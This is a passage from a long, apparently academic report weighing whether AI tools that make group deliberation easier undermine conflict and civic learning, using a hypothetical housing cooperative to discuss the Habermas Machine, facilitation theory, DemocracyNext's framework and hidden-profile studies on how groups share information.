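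Many groups never get as far as meeting because they lack the paperwork. Peter Levine (2026), who works on civic education at Tufts University, argues in *a chatbot for civic action* that effective groups need documents such as agendas, budgets, job descriptions and mission statements. New groups can use a language model to find out which documents they need and to draft them. Since 2025 Levine has offered a chatbot called Civic Helpdesk for groups working on any issue. A team of Tufts students has built a more sophisticated one, Sage, for communities facing wildfires. Sage draws on documents about running voluntary groups that Levine helped to choose, and it encourages people to stop using the AI and talk to each other.

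Levine would like to teach people these skills but thinks it's unrealistic to teach millions of adults. If software handles the drafting, members can spend their time on the substance. For small groups, this is probably the most persuasive version of the case, because it comes from someone who wants people to learn self-government. It also fits Freeman's diagnosis. A group of friends who would never have written down how they make decisions might do so if a chatbot offered them a draft.

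Levine's post describes the tools and the thinking behind them but gives no results from groups that have used them. It's also hard to separate paperwork from the decisions it contains. An agenda is mostly paperwork, but a budget for the new heating requires deciding whether large flats pay more than small ones. If members adopt a drafted budget without noticing that choice, the software has made it for them. They could avoid this by asking for two or three drafts that share the cost differently. Enríquez and colleagues recommend something similar, because people tend to anchor on a single suggestion.

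A cooperative can rotate the chair, set a finishing time and ask someone to take minutes, all without AI. Enríquez and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they say that the choice is between AI designed for good deliberation and AI designed to hold people's attention, though that may be true of national debate on social media. They grant that well-designed discussion tools can work without AI at modest scale.

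### Whether people will come

Using AI to make taking part easier is self-defeating if the AI puts people off. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, tested whether it does in February 2025 with 1,850 people, using quotas to match the German adult population. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in an organised discussion, drawn from 12 that included summarising, translating and fact-checking. The researchers randomly attributed three to AI and three to humans. After each description, people said how interested they would be in taking part and answered five questions about the quality they expected, such as whether they trusted the process.

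When AI did the task, average interest was 0.30 points lower and expected quality was 0.29 points lower, which the researchers call the AI penalty. The penalty was fairly small, at about 0.15 standard deviations for interest and 0.22 for quality, but it varied a lot between people. The researchers estimate that interest would drop by about 0.47 points for an otherwise typical person whose worry about AI's risks was one standard deviation above average, and by about 0.13 points for someone one standard deviation below. There was little or no penalty among people who saw large benefits in AI, or among those inclined to think it could develop human traits such as a sense of humour.

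Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new divide based on attitudes to AI rather than education and social background. A city that adopted AI to reach shift workers might lose some participants who are sceptical of AI, whatever their jobs. In an exploratory analysis of individual tasks, people were especially wary of AI that summarised comments and organised arguments, the jobs advocates most want to give it, but rated AI fact-checking about the same as human fact-checking.

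One reply is that nobody in the study used an AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) makes this point by contrasting the survey with the Habermas Machine experiments, whose participants moderately preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch give a good answer in the published version of the survey study. Participants in such experiments are required or given an incentive to take part, but real deliberation is voluntary, and people who stay away never find out that they might have liked it. This matters most when a city is recruiting strangers. Members of a cooperative already have a reason to come, and they could try a tool for one meeting and then vote on whether to keep it.

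Advocates can better reply that the survey compared AI with a human doing the same job, but many groups have no human to do it. The cooperative won't hire a professional to summarise 12,000 words. The experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer an AI summary to none, which is the choice most small groups face. Attitudes may also have changed since early 2025, in either direction.

Enríquez and colleagues suggest making AI assistance optional, which would keep some sceptics involved. That works for help with writing a comment but not for transcription, because a member who objects can't attend the meeting without being recorded.

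### Whether easy participation is shallow

The other objection is that people who take part with little effort may contribute little and get little out of it. A member could skim a summary, ask a chatbot for an opinion and vote within five minutes. Enríquez and colleagues warn that people who let language models form their opinions may end up with less coherent preferences and less ability to reason for themselves. Tessler and colleagues raise a related worry that if members never talk directly, they might endorse a proposal but fail to carry it out because they haven't built trust in each other. This matters for the cooperative, whose members will have to live together with the new heating for years after they vote.

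Advocates can answer that five minutes is an improvement for anyone who would otherwise have done nothing. In the cooperative, though, a summary might also lead members who would have read all the comments to stop doing so, and whether the group gains depends on how many members of each kind it has.

They can also point out that AI doesn't have to make people think less. Enríquez and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Enríquez in which a language model asked people to set out the arguments for their own position and gave them no new information. People's views became less extreme, apparently because they got better at seeing other perspectives, and they felt no less in control than people in the other conditions. Because a tool like this gives people more thinking to do, the experiment supports using AI in deliberation but doesn't quite support making deliberation easy.

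Finally, a group can use the time it saves for discussion. The summary frees about 47 minutes for each member of the cooperative, enough for the 10 opponents to explain their objections and the other 30 to respond. The members could just as well go home early, in which case they would decide sooner but debate no more than before.

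## The case for preserving friction

People who want the cooperative's members to keep arguing in the hall give two independent reasons. Some think conflict is part of what politics is for, so a tool that makes disagreement go away removes something valuable even if everyone likes the result. Others think people learn to govern themselves only by doing it, so members lose practice whenever software does it for them.

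### Berlin and Mouffe on conflict

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that some disagreements have no right answer. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1969) attacks the old belief that all genuine values are compatible and that people could have all of them with enough reason or knowledge. Ordinary experience suggests otherwise, because people keep having to choose "between ends equally ultimate" and give up some of one to get more of another. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he gives the example of strict justice, which some people hold as an absolute value although it is incompatible with mercy.

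Berlin separates these conflicts from disputes about means. Where people agree on ends, he says, the remaining questions are technical, and "experts or machines" could settle them. In the cooperative, the four opponents who doubt that the boiler needs replacing are mostly disputing a fact. A second survey could settle that, and the members would lose little by letting software read the survey. The six who can't afford the increase raise a different problem. Equal charges treat every flat alike, while charges scaled to income protect the neighbour who already heats only one room, and the cooperative can't fully do both. Even a good compromise would require somebody to give something up, and if Berlin is right, no survey or software can show otherwise.

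Berlin claims only that conflict "can never wholly be eliminated from human life", and he expects people to find practical compromises. His claim implies that a tool can't end disagreement permanently, but not that groups should have more of it.

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe makes the stronger claim that democracy needs conflict. *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (Mouffe, 2000) replies to the philosophers John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas, who hoped that free and equal people, reasoning under fair conditions, could reach an agreement deeper than a truce. To set aside disputes that would prevent this agreement, Rawls moves religious and moral doctrines into private life, and Habermas separates questions about the good life from questions of justice. Each accuses the other of relying on contested assumptions, and Mouffe thinks both are right. Mouffe argues that because no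 procedure is neutral, whoever closes a discussion has excluded some possibilities and should take responsibility for that instead of pointing to a rule. A chair who announces that "the system found we agree on a three-year increase" avoids this responsibility by pointing to a program.

Mouffe wants opponents to treat each other as adversaries rather than enemies. People want to destroy an enemy, but they accept an adversary's right to defend ideas they oppose. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these require. They can compromise, though Mouffe calls compromises "temporary respites in an ongoing confrontation". The cooperative's norm of criticising the budget and not the treasurer is a small example of treating opponents as adversaries. The Habermas Machine keeps members from finding out who disagrees with them. That probably prevents some enmity,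 but it also gives members no practice in treating an opponent as an adversary.

Mouffe borrows an image from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that slippery ice is ideal in a sense, but nobody can walk on it, "so we need friction". She predicts that too much emphasis on consensus leads to apathy, and that people then direct their passions towards causes that democratic politics can't manage. The essay offers no data for this empirical claim, which is about whole countries with competing parties. Conflict harms neighbours who share a stairwell in ways it doesn't harm voters in a national election, so the case for a "vibrant clash" is weaker in a building of 40.

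### Objections to a machine that seeks agreement

Wichers's Noema essay *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* applies Berlin's view to AI. The designers of the Habermas Machine trained it to maximise endorsement and treated convergence as a sign of success, so they had chosen agreement as the goal before any participant logged on. Wichers thinks better training can't fix this, because any AI system has to optimise for something, and optimising means choosing some values over others. Wichers also argues that "the losing side of an algorithm has no standing", whereas people who lose a vote can oppose the result and try to reverse it later.

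As an objection to optimisation in general, this would also count against majority voting, which favours certain outcomes by design and which somebody had to choose. Wichers accepts Taiwan's use of Polis, although she points out that its scoring pushes divisive statements into the background. She also approves of the chatbot of Team Mirai, a Japanese party, because it gathered voters' concerns and left the party to choose among them. Her real distinction is between tools that feed into a conflict and tools that replace it. Which kind a tool is depends heavily on what a group does with the output. A draft from the Habermas Machine feeds into the conflict if the cooperative spends an evening debating it, but replaces the conflict if the chair files it as the decision.

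In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) objects to the system's design because participants write and rank alone, so they never have to defend an opinion to anyone. He argues that the system aggregates the preferences people bring with them, whereas deliberation should help people work out what to want. He also thinks the designers misread Habermas, after whom they named the system. Habermas asks people to be open to agreement but doesn't require them to reach it, and in 2022 he called consensus "unattainable". His theory also requires that people can challenge any topic or procedure and reopen any outcome. In the experiments, a language model generated the questions and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments, so participants had no say over the agenda.

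Palomo Hernández concedes that a group could bring its own question to the machine, as the cooperative would, and that many of his criticisms also apply to discussions that human organisers run. He also acknowledges that he worked from the designers' publications, without seeing the machine in use.

He is less convincing when he says that the machine has failed if it doesn't produce an agreement. In the 2024 procedure, the top-ranked draft won even if nobody liked it much, so a group that agreed on nothing would still have got a statement. That seems more worrying than an open failure, because readers can't tell from the statement's text whether the group supported it. Publishing members' endorsement ratings next to the statement would help.

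In *Computation and Deliberation*, a 2024 post on the blog of the computing magazine CACM, technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra worries that people who assume AI is neutral may criticise its text less, making the system a "consensus machine". He offers this as a possibility, without data. The available evidence is mixed. In the Habermas Machine experiments, outside raters thought the machine's statements were less likely than the human mediators' to reflect the writer's own opinion, which fits his worry. But participants did criticise the drafts when the procedure asked them to, and Germans surveyed by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected AI to make discussions worse, not fairer. To test Sætra's concern directly, researchers could show two groups the same statement, tell one that a neighbour wrote it and the other that software did, and count each group's objections.

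Sætra also points out that the experiments measured agreement but not whether participants came to trust or respect each other. In their later paper, Tessler and colleagues accept that trust and empathy are largely absent when people never interact. They reply that participants often reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. Participants may therefore have learned what their opponents think, which is useful, without learning how to deal with them.

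### Which tools the objection applies to

The designers' main reply is that a group statement doesn't have to hide disagreement. Tessler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a statement "need not express a singular view" and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a settled disagreement. Their 2026 paper suggests the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". It also describes the machine's outputs as proposals that people can criticise, approve or reject. For the cooperative, such a statement might read: "We agree that the heating needs replacing within two years. We disagree about whether members on low incomes should pay less." Berlin would have little reason to object to this statement, and members could use it as the agenda for their next meeting.

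This reply shows what the technology could do, but it only partly defends the system the researchers tested. They trained that system to produce statements that members would endorse, so it would state a disagreement sharply only if it predicted that members would like the statement better that way. Participants could give a statement a low rating, but in the final choice they had to pick one of two statements. A group that used the machine for real decisions could add a vote on whether to adopt the text. Even then, the option to reject it would be of little use if rejecting it meant starting again late at night.

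The objection about conflict applies most clearly to tools that have to return one agreed text, and hardly at all to scheduling or translation. Opinion maps are in between. They show that camps exist, which Mouffe would probably welcome, but their consensus lists can rank a minority's main demand near the bottom. Mouffe's theory also suggests that the maps could create new camps, because she thinks politics helps to create people's identities and doesn't simply represent existing ones. Polis always divides participants into at least two groups. The six members who are short of money and the four who doubt the survey might start to see themselves as one opposition because the map put them together.

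A tool can also close a question without writing a consensus statement, for example by marking it "Aligned" in automatic meeting notes. It is therefore better to judge an output by whether dissenters can find their objection in it, and raise it again before the group acts, than by its type. A summary that drops the minority's view would fail this test, even though a consensus statement with a section on remaining disputes would pass.

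### Learning to govern by governing

The fullest versions of the argument that friction educates people come from Alexis de Tocqueville, John Stuart Mill and Carole Pateman, who all valued participation for its effect on the participants. Mouffe offers some support, since she thinks that practices rather than arguments turn people into democratic citizens. Berlin is less useful here because he suggested that liberals value the right to take part in government chiefly as a protection for individual freedom.

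In *Democracy in America* (1835 and 1840), Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in the 1830s, compared New England's town meetings to primary schools because they put liberty within people's reach and taught them to use it. He was also certain that juries benefited the jurors, though he wasn't sure they helped the parties to a lawsuit.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that even where officials would do a job better than ordinary people, it is often better for the people to do it, because the work educates them. His examples included juries, local government and voluntary associations. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that even a despot who managed everything well would make people passive, because people who have no part in a decision have little reason to think about it.

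Pateman's *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970) extended the argument to workplaces. People who take part gain skills and confidence that help them take part again, so a participatory system can sustain itself. Pateman also distinguished full participation, in which every member has equal power to decide, from partial participation, in which people can influence a decision that somebody else makes. In pseudo-participation, managers hold discussions to get workers to accept what the managers have already decided. Members of a cooperative who vote on an AI assistant's draft keep the power to decide. But if the chair has already settled on the draft and uses the vote to get members to accept it, the vote is closer to pseudo-participation.

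On this view, the members' effort is part of what the meeting produces, so they can be worse off when someone else reaches a better decision for them. Suppose an AI-drafted heating plan would cost each of 40 flats £5 a month less than the plan the members would work out themselves, a total saving of £2,400 a year. Mill's principle implies that the cooperative might be right to give up that money to keep the practice, but it gives no way to work out how much practice is worth £2,400. The members who could least afford the extra £5 might reasonably prefer the cheaper plan.

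In *Considerations*, Mill proposed that a small expert commission draft laws, which Parliament could pass, reject or send back but not write. The Habermas Machine's designers describe its role in much the same way, with the members in place of Parliament. However, Mill expected most citizens to get their practice on juries and in local offices, and a housing cooperative is more like a jury or a local office than like Parliament.

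### What would have to be true

The educative argument counts against a particular AI tool only if several claims about it are true, and researchers could test each of them.

One argument for preserving friction works only if people learn from taking part. A fair test would compare the members who chair, draft and argue to similar members who don't, and would account for confident people tending to volunteer first. Tessler and colleagues note that research on citizens' assemblies suggests they can either increase or decrease people's later participation in politics, so it doesn't settle the question.

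The tool also has to replace the part of group discussion that teaches. Palomo Hernández says that the Habermas Machine leaves aside participants' skill at giving reasons, or at least makes it unnecessary. That slightly overstates the problem, because participants write an opinion, usually with a justification, and later a critique. But nobody replies to tell them that their argument is weak, or to ask how they would manage on a pensioner's income.

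The amount of practice a tool displaces also depends on who was doing the work. In many associations, the same three people chair the meetings, draft the proposals and take the minutes. If software took over those jobs in the cooperative, three members would lose practice and the other 37 would lose almost none. Banning the software would preserve the friction without teaching the 37 anything. Mill's argument therefore supports rotating the jobs at least as strongly as it supports keeping AI out.

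For this argument to hold, the loss of skill also has to last. If members could relearn how to chair a meeting in one awkward evening after their AI subscription lapsed, the harm would be small. Tocqueville expected that when governments took over the work of associations, people would forget how to act together. They would then need the government more, and it would take over still more of their work. Whether AI has a similar effect on people's skills is an empirical question.

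Defenders of friction also assume that it matters whether members can manage without the tool. An advocate of ease could reply that the software will always be available, and that few people regret losing the ability to do long division. The best answer is probably that members need some of the skill to supervise the software. Someone who has never negotiated a compromise may not notice that a fluent draft has left out the hardship fund.

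The educative argument can also support using more AI. Peixoto (2025), in *The Algorithmic Hand*, calls deliberation "a school for democratic citizenship" and gives this as one reason to extend it to far more people. Tessler and colleagues observe that a Deliberative Poll educates only its participants and hope that cheaper mediation would let more people join. This is a good reply if the larger version still includes the exchange people learn from. If 4,000 people each write to a machine and never hear from one another, they may learn much less than 40 people talking in a hall.

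### Commitment and wasted time

Some people argue that effort is worth preserving because members stand by decisions they have worked for. Pateman found a version of this argument in Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who thought that people accept a result more readily when they have taken part in reaching it. The argument is both moral and psychological.

The moral claim is that a member who argued against the charge and lost has more reason to pay it than a member who just received a bill. That seems right, but it depends on whether she had a fair chance to change the outcome. A well-run one-hour meeting might give her that chance just as well as three long evenings would.

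The psychological claim is that people value what they have put effort into. There is evidence for this, but it offers little support for long meetings. Aronson and Mills (1959), in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*, had some women go through an embarrassing initiation before joining a discussion group. These women rated a deliberately dull recording of the group more highly than women who had joined easily. If meetings work in the same way, members could become as attached to a bad heating plan as to a good one. Tessler and colleagues saw a similar risk in their own results, and tested revisions that ignored participants' critiques partly to check that people weren't favouring the revised statements just because they had worked on them.

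The larger objection is that people can use practice and commitment as excuses for wasting others' time. A chair who lets a meeting drift for three hours can claim that the members needed the experience. An extra two-hour meeting takes a combined 80 hours of the cooperative members' time.

Mill's and Tocqueville's examples suggest a limit to the case for friction. Jurors learn by weighing evidence and reaching a verdict, not by waiting for the trial to start. Anyone who defends a slow part of a meeting should therefore be able to say which members get practice from it, and in what. Hearing out the 10 opponents meets that standard, but waiting while the secretary retypes a paragraph doesn't.

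## The case for removing some friction and keeping the rest

Many people find both of the previous arguments partly right. They would let software find an evening that suits 40 people, but they would object if it told the 10 opponents what to think. This selective position is useful only if it also helps decide harder cases, such as whether software should summarise comments or keep a meeting in order. Facilitators faced this problem decades before language models, because someone who runs meetings well can leave a group with no reason to learn how to run them.

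### Basic and developmental facilitation

Roger Schwarz, the organisational psychologist who wrote *The Skilled Facilitator* (1994), separates a group's process (how members talk, handle conflict and reach decisions) from its content (what they are deciding about). *Facilitating learning and change in groups and group sessions* quotes his definition of a facilitator as someone who is neutral on the substance and intervenes to improve how the group solves problems. A facilitator who supplied content would make members less responsible for their own problems. By that standard, the Habermas Machine does more than facilitate, because it writes the terms of the compromise.

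*The Skilled Facilitator Fieldbook* (Schwarz, Davidson and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes between basic and developmental facilitation. In basic facilitation, the facilitator guides the process while the group solves a particular problem. The group reaches a decision but will need help again next time. In developmental facilitation, members solve the problem and also learn to run their own process.

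Suppose the cooperative hires a facilitator for the heating meeting, and the treasurer interrupts a pensioner twice. A basic facilitator asks the treasurer to let her finish. A developmental facilitator asks the members what just happened, waits for somebody to notice, and gets them to work out what one of them could say next time. The second approach takes longer and is probably less pleasant for the treasurer.

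In a passage from his book in *Defining Forms of Group Work* (2019), Schwarz says facilitators should generally intervene in ways that reduce the group's dependence on them, ideally by teaching members to facilitate. The Quality Assurance Project's *Reference Manual* (2001) sets the same goal, but adds that a team is unlikely to be very productive without some help while it learns. Schwarz also conceded that research on whether better process makes groups more effective had produced mixed results, so developmental facilitation, which teaches groups to facilitate themselves, assumes that process matters.

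### Schein's three kinds of help

In *A General Philosophy of Helping*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, MIT psychologist Edgar Schein compared three ways of helping. The helper can act as an expert and answer the client's question, which works if it is the right question. The helper can also act as a doctor, who diagnoses the problem and prescribes a cure, assuming the patient will stay healthy afterward. In *process consultation*, the helper mostly asks questions, so that clients work out for themselves what is wrong and pick up some of the helper's skills.

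Schein's main worry about experts and doctors was that clients who hand over a problem can relax and wait for an answer. They can then easily distance themselves from the helper's advice. If the cooperative asked a chatbot for a heating plan, members who disliked the plan could dismiss it as the chatbot's idea.

But Schein didn't think helpers should keep quiet while a client made a mistake. He advised them to start with questions and to supply expertise when the client really needed it. He had no list of tasks that a helper should always do or always leave alone, and he found that knowing when to change roles was his greatest problem. If an experienced consultant in the room had to keep revising his choice of role, a setting the chair picks before the meeting will sometimes be wrong.

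His method for employee surveys suggests a way to divide the work between software and people. Each group at the bottom of the organisation sees its own results first, without its supervisor present. Its members correct the results and decide which problems they can deal with themselves, and only the rest go up to the next level. The cooperative could handle an AI summary similarly. The six members who can't afford the increase would correct the paragraph about their objections before the other 34 read it. Software would do the typing and sorting, but the six would still have to agree on what their objection was.

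### Seven "muscles" and three classes of task

Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) apply the selective position to software in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, written for DemocracyNext. DemocracyNext promotes citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people study a public question and make recommendations together. The full argument is in DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* ("DelibTech" is short for deliberative technology).

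DemocracyNext calls the abilities people use in deliberation "muscles" because people strengthen them with practice and lose them through disuse. The seven muscles are self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. Vulnerability includes sharing feelings and tolerating conflict, and collaboration means moving from individual opinions to a shared judgement. The list overlaps heavily with what this report calls capacity for self-governance, though DemocracyNext writes more about assemblies than about chairing an ordinary committee.

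To sort tools, DemocracyNext borrows a distinction from the complexity scientist David Krakauer. A *complementary* tool leaves the user's own ability intact or stronger when somebody takes the tool away. People who have trained with an abacus, for example, can still do arithmetic without one. A *competitive* tool leaves the ability weaker. DemocracyNext gives examples of both for every muscle, including these:

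| Muscle | Competitive use | Complementary use |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | A chatbot infers a participant's position from demographic data | Software asks participants to set out their values and look for tensions between them |
| Vulnerability | Software softens harsh language before the other person sees it | Software points out that an emerging consensus hasn't dealt with a strong objection |
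| Facilitation | An AI moderator decides who speaks and enforces rigid time limits | Private prompts help a novice facilitator notice who hasn't spoken |

The result of Krakauer's test depends on the comparison. Suppose the cooperative's members score 4 out of 10 for running a meeting, use an AI moderator for a year, and still score 4 once they stop using it. The moderator looks complementary because their ability has persisted. But suppose the members of a similar cooperative took turns as chair that year and improved from 4 to 6. Then the moderator may have kept the first group from improving by two points, which a before-and-after comparison would miss.

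DemocracyNext also divides tasks by what a group gives up when it automates them. A group loses almost nothing by automating transcription, translation, captioning and scheduling, because they take up time without giving anyone practice in deliberating. When AI writes a first-draft summary or shortens a long list of questions to an expert, participants lose some practice, but the gain in speed or reach may justify that loss, and they can still challenge the result. Automation is self-defeating when it takes over making sense of the discussion, facilitating it, or the emotional work of facing another person, because those activities are what make the discussion a deliberation.

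The extreme case is a platform such as Artificial Societies, which builds a simulated population from data about people's behaviour and uses it to predict what the public would think. DemocracyNext objects that nobody learns anything from this. It also argues that real participants can use what they learn from each other to fix weak proposals, and so produce something better than an average of their initial opinions. That second objection is about the quality of decisions, so it would matter even to someone with no interest in civic education.

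Enríquez, Pei and Pentland distinguish between access and deliberation. The main addition here is a middle category, where a group knowingly gives up some practice in exchange for something else. This category is probably the most useful one for a volunteer committee, because it lets members accept a summary while admitting that they lose some practice by doing so.

### Why the classes don't settle every case

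As with drafts from the Habermas Machine, the value of a summary depends largely on what members do with it. Using one is a reasonable tradeoff if they compare it with the original comments and rewrite half of it, but self-defeating if the chair reads it aloud and calls a vote. The classes therefore apply to ways of working more than to products, so the cooperative couldn't use them just by checking a product's features.

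DemocracyNext openly leaves unresolved the case where a tool produces a measurably better recommendation that participants understand but could not have produced themselves. For the cooperative, this might be a loan schedule that members can follow but could not have calculated. Accepting it seems reasonable as long as members can still argue about who pays.

A more general weakness is that DemocracyNext mostly classifies tools by reasoning about them. It acknowledges that Krakauer's distinction is empirical and that researchers haven't put many of these technologies through the test. Its reasoning is convincing for scheduling, since it's hard to see how a calendar could make anyone worse at answering an objection. It is less convincing for the private prompts in the table. A new chair who gets a reminder whenever someone has been silent might learn to watch for quiet members, or might stop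 watching because the reminder always comes. The tool that points out neglected objections raises the same doubt, because members need to practise noticing them. Calling these tools "complementary" is a prediction until someone takes them away and checks how members do without them.

Predictions like these also depend on the setting. DemocracyNext thinks softening insults might prevent a fight in a volatile online forum but could leave people in an assembly less able to tolerate friction. The cooperative has both settings if its members quarrel in a group chat and later meet in a hall.

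Speaking time is another example. Stanford's online deliberation platform gives everyone in a small group the same amount. DemocracyNext objects that some people need longer to make a point, and that a good conversation sometimes includes a quick exchange between two people. Both points are true, but DemocracyNext underrates how much a timer can help in a group as unequal as the juries in the research Sanders cited. A pensioner whom the treasurer keeps interrupting may get to finish only because of the timer. The cooperative might sensibly start with one and drop it once members have learned to let each other speak.

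Software that prompts people for their opinions can also end up supplying those opinions. Assemblies in Japan have used Plural Reality's Cartographer. After participants hear an expert, it prompts them to record what they think and what they don't yet understand. Each table then reviews its members' answers on a shared screen before starting to talk. Shutaro Aoyama, one of the developers, has warned that the order of the questions and the wording of the summaries influence what people think. Aoyama calls the danger "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience), meaning that software produces a coherent opinion for someone, who then takes it for their own.

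One reply is that a rule can be useful without being automatic. A chair who asks what members would otherwise have practised, and whether they will still practise it, will get different answers at different meetings, much as Schein did. But a busy chair can nearly always find a reason to call a shortcut harmless this time.

### Trading one skill for another

A calculator may weaken a student's mental arithmetic but still let them attempt harder mathematics. DemocracyNext raises this example against its own framework and asks whether letting AI make sense of a discussion might likewise help people develop some other democratic ability. It leaves the question to future research.

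Suppose software sorts the cooperative members' comments into themes, and the members spend the hour they save negotiating the terms of a hardship fund. That would be a good trade, because they get less practice at finding patterns in one another's remarks but more practice at bargaining, which many groups badly need. If they go home early instead, they gain no new skill. The software is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell whether it is like a calculator without finding out how people used the time they saved.

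The comparison with a calculator is imperfect because people can often check a calculator's answer another way, while members who have stopped reading each other's comments may be unable to tell that a summary has left out a theme. Relying on the summary is therefore safer when a few members still read the original comments.

### Members who don't want training

Some people come to a meeting about heating because they want heating, and they may care little about improving how the group works. Schein learned this in 1965 from the top managers of a young high-tech company, who had asked him to help with communication. At the weekly meetings he joined, they interrupted, shouted and blamed each other. When he pointed this out, they thanked him, expressed regret and carried on exactly as before for many months.

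He eventually realised that the managers were fighting over which technologies and products would work, which nobody in the industry knew, and that this mattered more to them than good manners. He stopped trying to civilise them. Instead he wrote ideas on a flipchart before they got lost, and asked people in conflict to explain what they meant. The managers told him that now he was really helping. The company was growing rapidly and had an extremely good record of decisions, although the group broke most of his rules for working together.

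This is one consultant's account of one group, but it should worry anyone who wants to preserve friction for other people's benefit. Although the managers had asked for help with their process, they turned out to value having someone do part of the listening for them, which is closer to basic facilitation than to training.

Consultants have long recognised that clients may want only a solution. *Consulting Approaches Two Basic Styles* (1979) describes a doctor-patient arrangement in which management doesn't expect the consultant to teach anyone how to diagnose or solve problems. In *Initial contracting issues in small group facilitation*, Kolb (2004) treats basic and developmental facilitation as having different goals, which a facilitator and a group should discuss when they agree terms. One of Schwarz's own core values is free and informed choice, meaning that participants set their own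 objectives, so a facilitator who trained people without asking would violate it.

One answer is to ask the members what they want. Forty people are unlikely to agree, but they don't have to. If five want to learn to chair and 35 want to be home by nine, the five can take turns chairing, perhaps with prompts from software, and the others can accept whatever help gets them home on time. This spreads the experience of chairing only if the five aren't the people who have always run the meetings.

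DemocracyNext also replies that people outside the room have a stake. Society benefits when more people can guide a difficult discussion, and groups that depend on a few AI companies would suffer if prices rose or a company withdrew its model. Next year's members of the cooperative might also need someone who can run a meeting. These are good reasons to keep several people in the building who can do so, but much weaker reasons to make all 40 practise.

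### Dependence on human facilitators

Human facilitators can cause the same problem. DemocracyNext points out that a facilitator who does all the facilitating can leave a group no better at guiding itself than before. In *Cutting the Ties That Bind* (1998), the consultant Rosaria Taraschi described how this happens. A new team looks to its facilitator for answers. The more the facilitator responds, the more the team asks, and the less likely its members are to learn the skills themselves. Facilitators then find it hard to stop helping, partly because they enjoy being the expert and partly because skilled people step in automatically.

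When a team gets stuck, Taraschi recommends that the facilitator first ask what is happening, what the members think they should do and how that would help. The facilitator offers advice only at the fifth of six steps, and only if the team is still stuck. An AI assistant could follow the same order. Microsoft's plan to have AI answer unanswered questions would instead skip to the advice.

A facilitator can also withdraw by moving away from the group. In the Authentic Communication Group's *Developing the Group's Facilitation Skills While We Facilitate*, Martha Lasley describes a tense meeting between six large school districts that Paula Kellogg facilitated. The participants kept talking to Kellogg instead of each other, so she took her notepad and sat away from the table. They began talking to one another, and at the end she reviewed with them how the meeting had worked. Kellogg thought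 they had learned something about facilitating, but Lasley reports no check on how later meetings went. Advocates of human facilitation therefore also need to test its benefits, and it would be unfair to hold AI to a standard that people haven't shown they meet.

AI could still make dependence more common, because it is cheap and always available. A cooperative that can afford a facilitator only once a year has to run its other meetings itself, but software can attend every one. The incentives may be no better than they were for consultants, who, as Schein observed, stay employed when their clients relapse. A company that sells subscriptions has little reason to build an assistant that its customers outgrow. The cooperative could avoid this dependence by switching the assistant off at every third meeting, provided that those meetings include some real decisions.

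## Whether disagreement improves a group's decisions

An evening of argument is easier to justify if it gives the cooperative a better heating plan as well as some practice. Psychologists were studying whether disagreement helps groups decide long before language models could write summaries. Many of their experiments give small groups of students a task with a known best answer, so the researchers can score the result.

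### When each member knows something different

A *hidden profile* is a task in which each member holds different facts, and the group can identify the best option only by pooling them. Suppose three members of the cooperative form a committee to choose between a gas boiler and a heat pump. Four points favour the boiler and seven favour the heat pump, all equally important. Everyone knows the boiler's four points, but most of the heat pump's points are scattered among the members.

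| Member | Boiler points known | Heat-pump points known |
|---|---|---|
| Treasurer | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Woman in flat 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 5 |
| Pensioner | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 6, 7 |
| All three together | 4 points | 7 points |

Each of them arrives preferring the boiler by four points to three, so an immediate vote would be unanimous and wrong. The numbers come from an example in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985). Stasser and Titus predicted that talking often wouldn't fix the problem, because a fact three people know has three chances of coming up, while a fact only one person knows has one. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer.

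Suppose each member has a 50 per cent chance of mentioning any fact she knows. A fact known to all three comes up with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875, and a fact known to only one comes up half the time. On average the committee hears 3.5 boiler points and 3.9 heat-pump points, so the heat pump's lead shrinks from three points to about 0.4. If members who favour the boiler mention a heat-pump point only 30 per cent of the time, the committee hears 3.5 points for the boiler and about 2.5 for the heat pump. The discussion then probably makes members more confident in the wrong choice.

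Stasser and Titus asked students in groups of four to choose among three invented candidates for student president. One candidate had eight good attributes and the others had four each. When every member had read everything, 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided his good attributes among the members, only 18 per cent did, although each group still had all the facts between them. In groups where the members' information mostly favoured the same weaker candidate, his support rose from 61 per cent before the discussion to 75 per cent after it.

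Other researchers have repeated this result many times. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis and found that groups decided better when they brought up more of their unshared information. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had found the same thing in groups of three deciding which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts all three members knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

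### Disagreement before the discussion

Stasser and Titus also expected groups to do better if their members arrived disagreeing. In some groups, they gave two members information favouring one weak candidate and two members information favouring the other. Of these groups, 12 per cent found the best candidate, compared with 24 per cent of groups whose information all pointed the same way. This difference was the opposite of what they expected, though it wasn't statistically significant.

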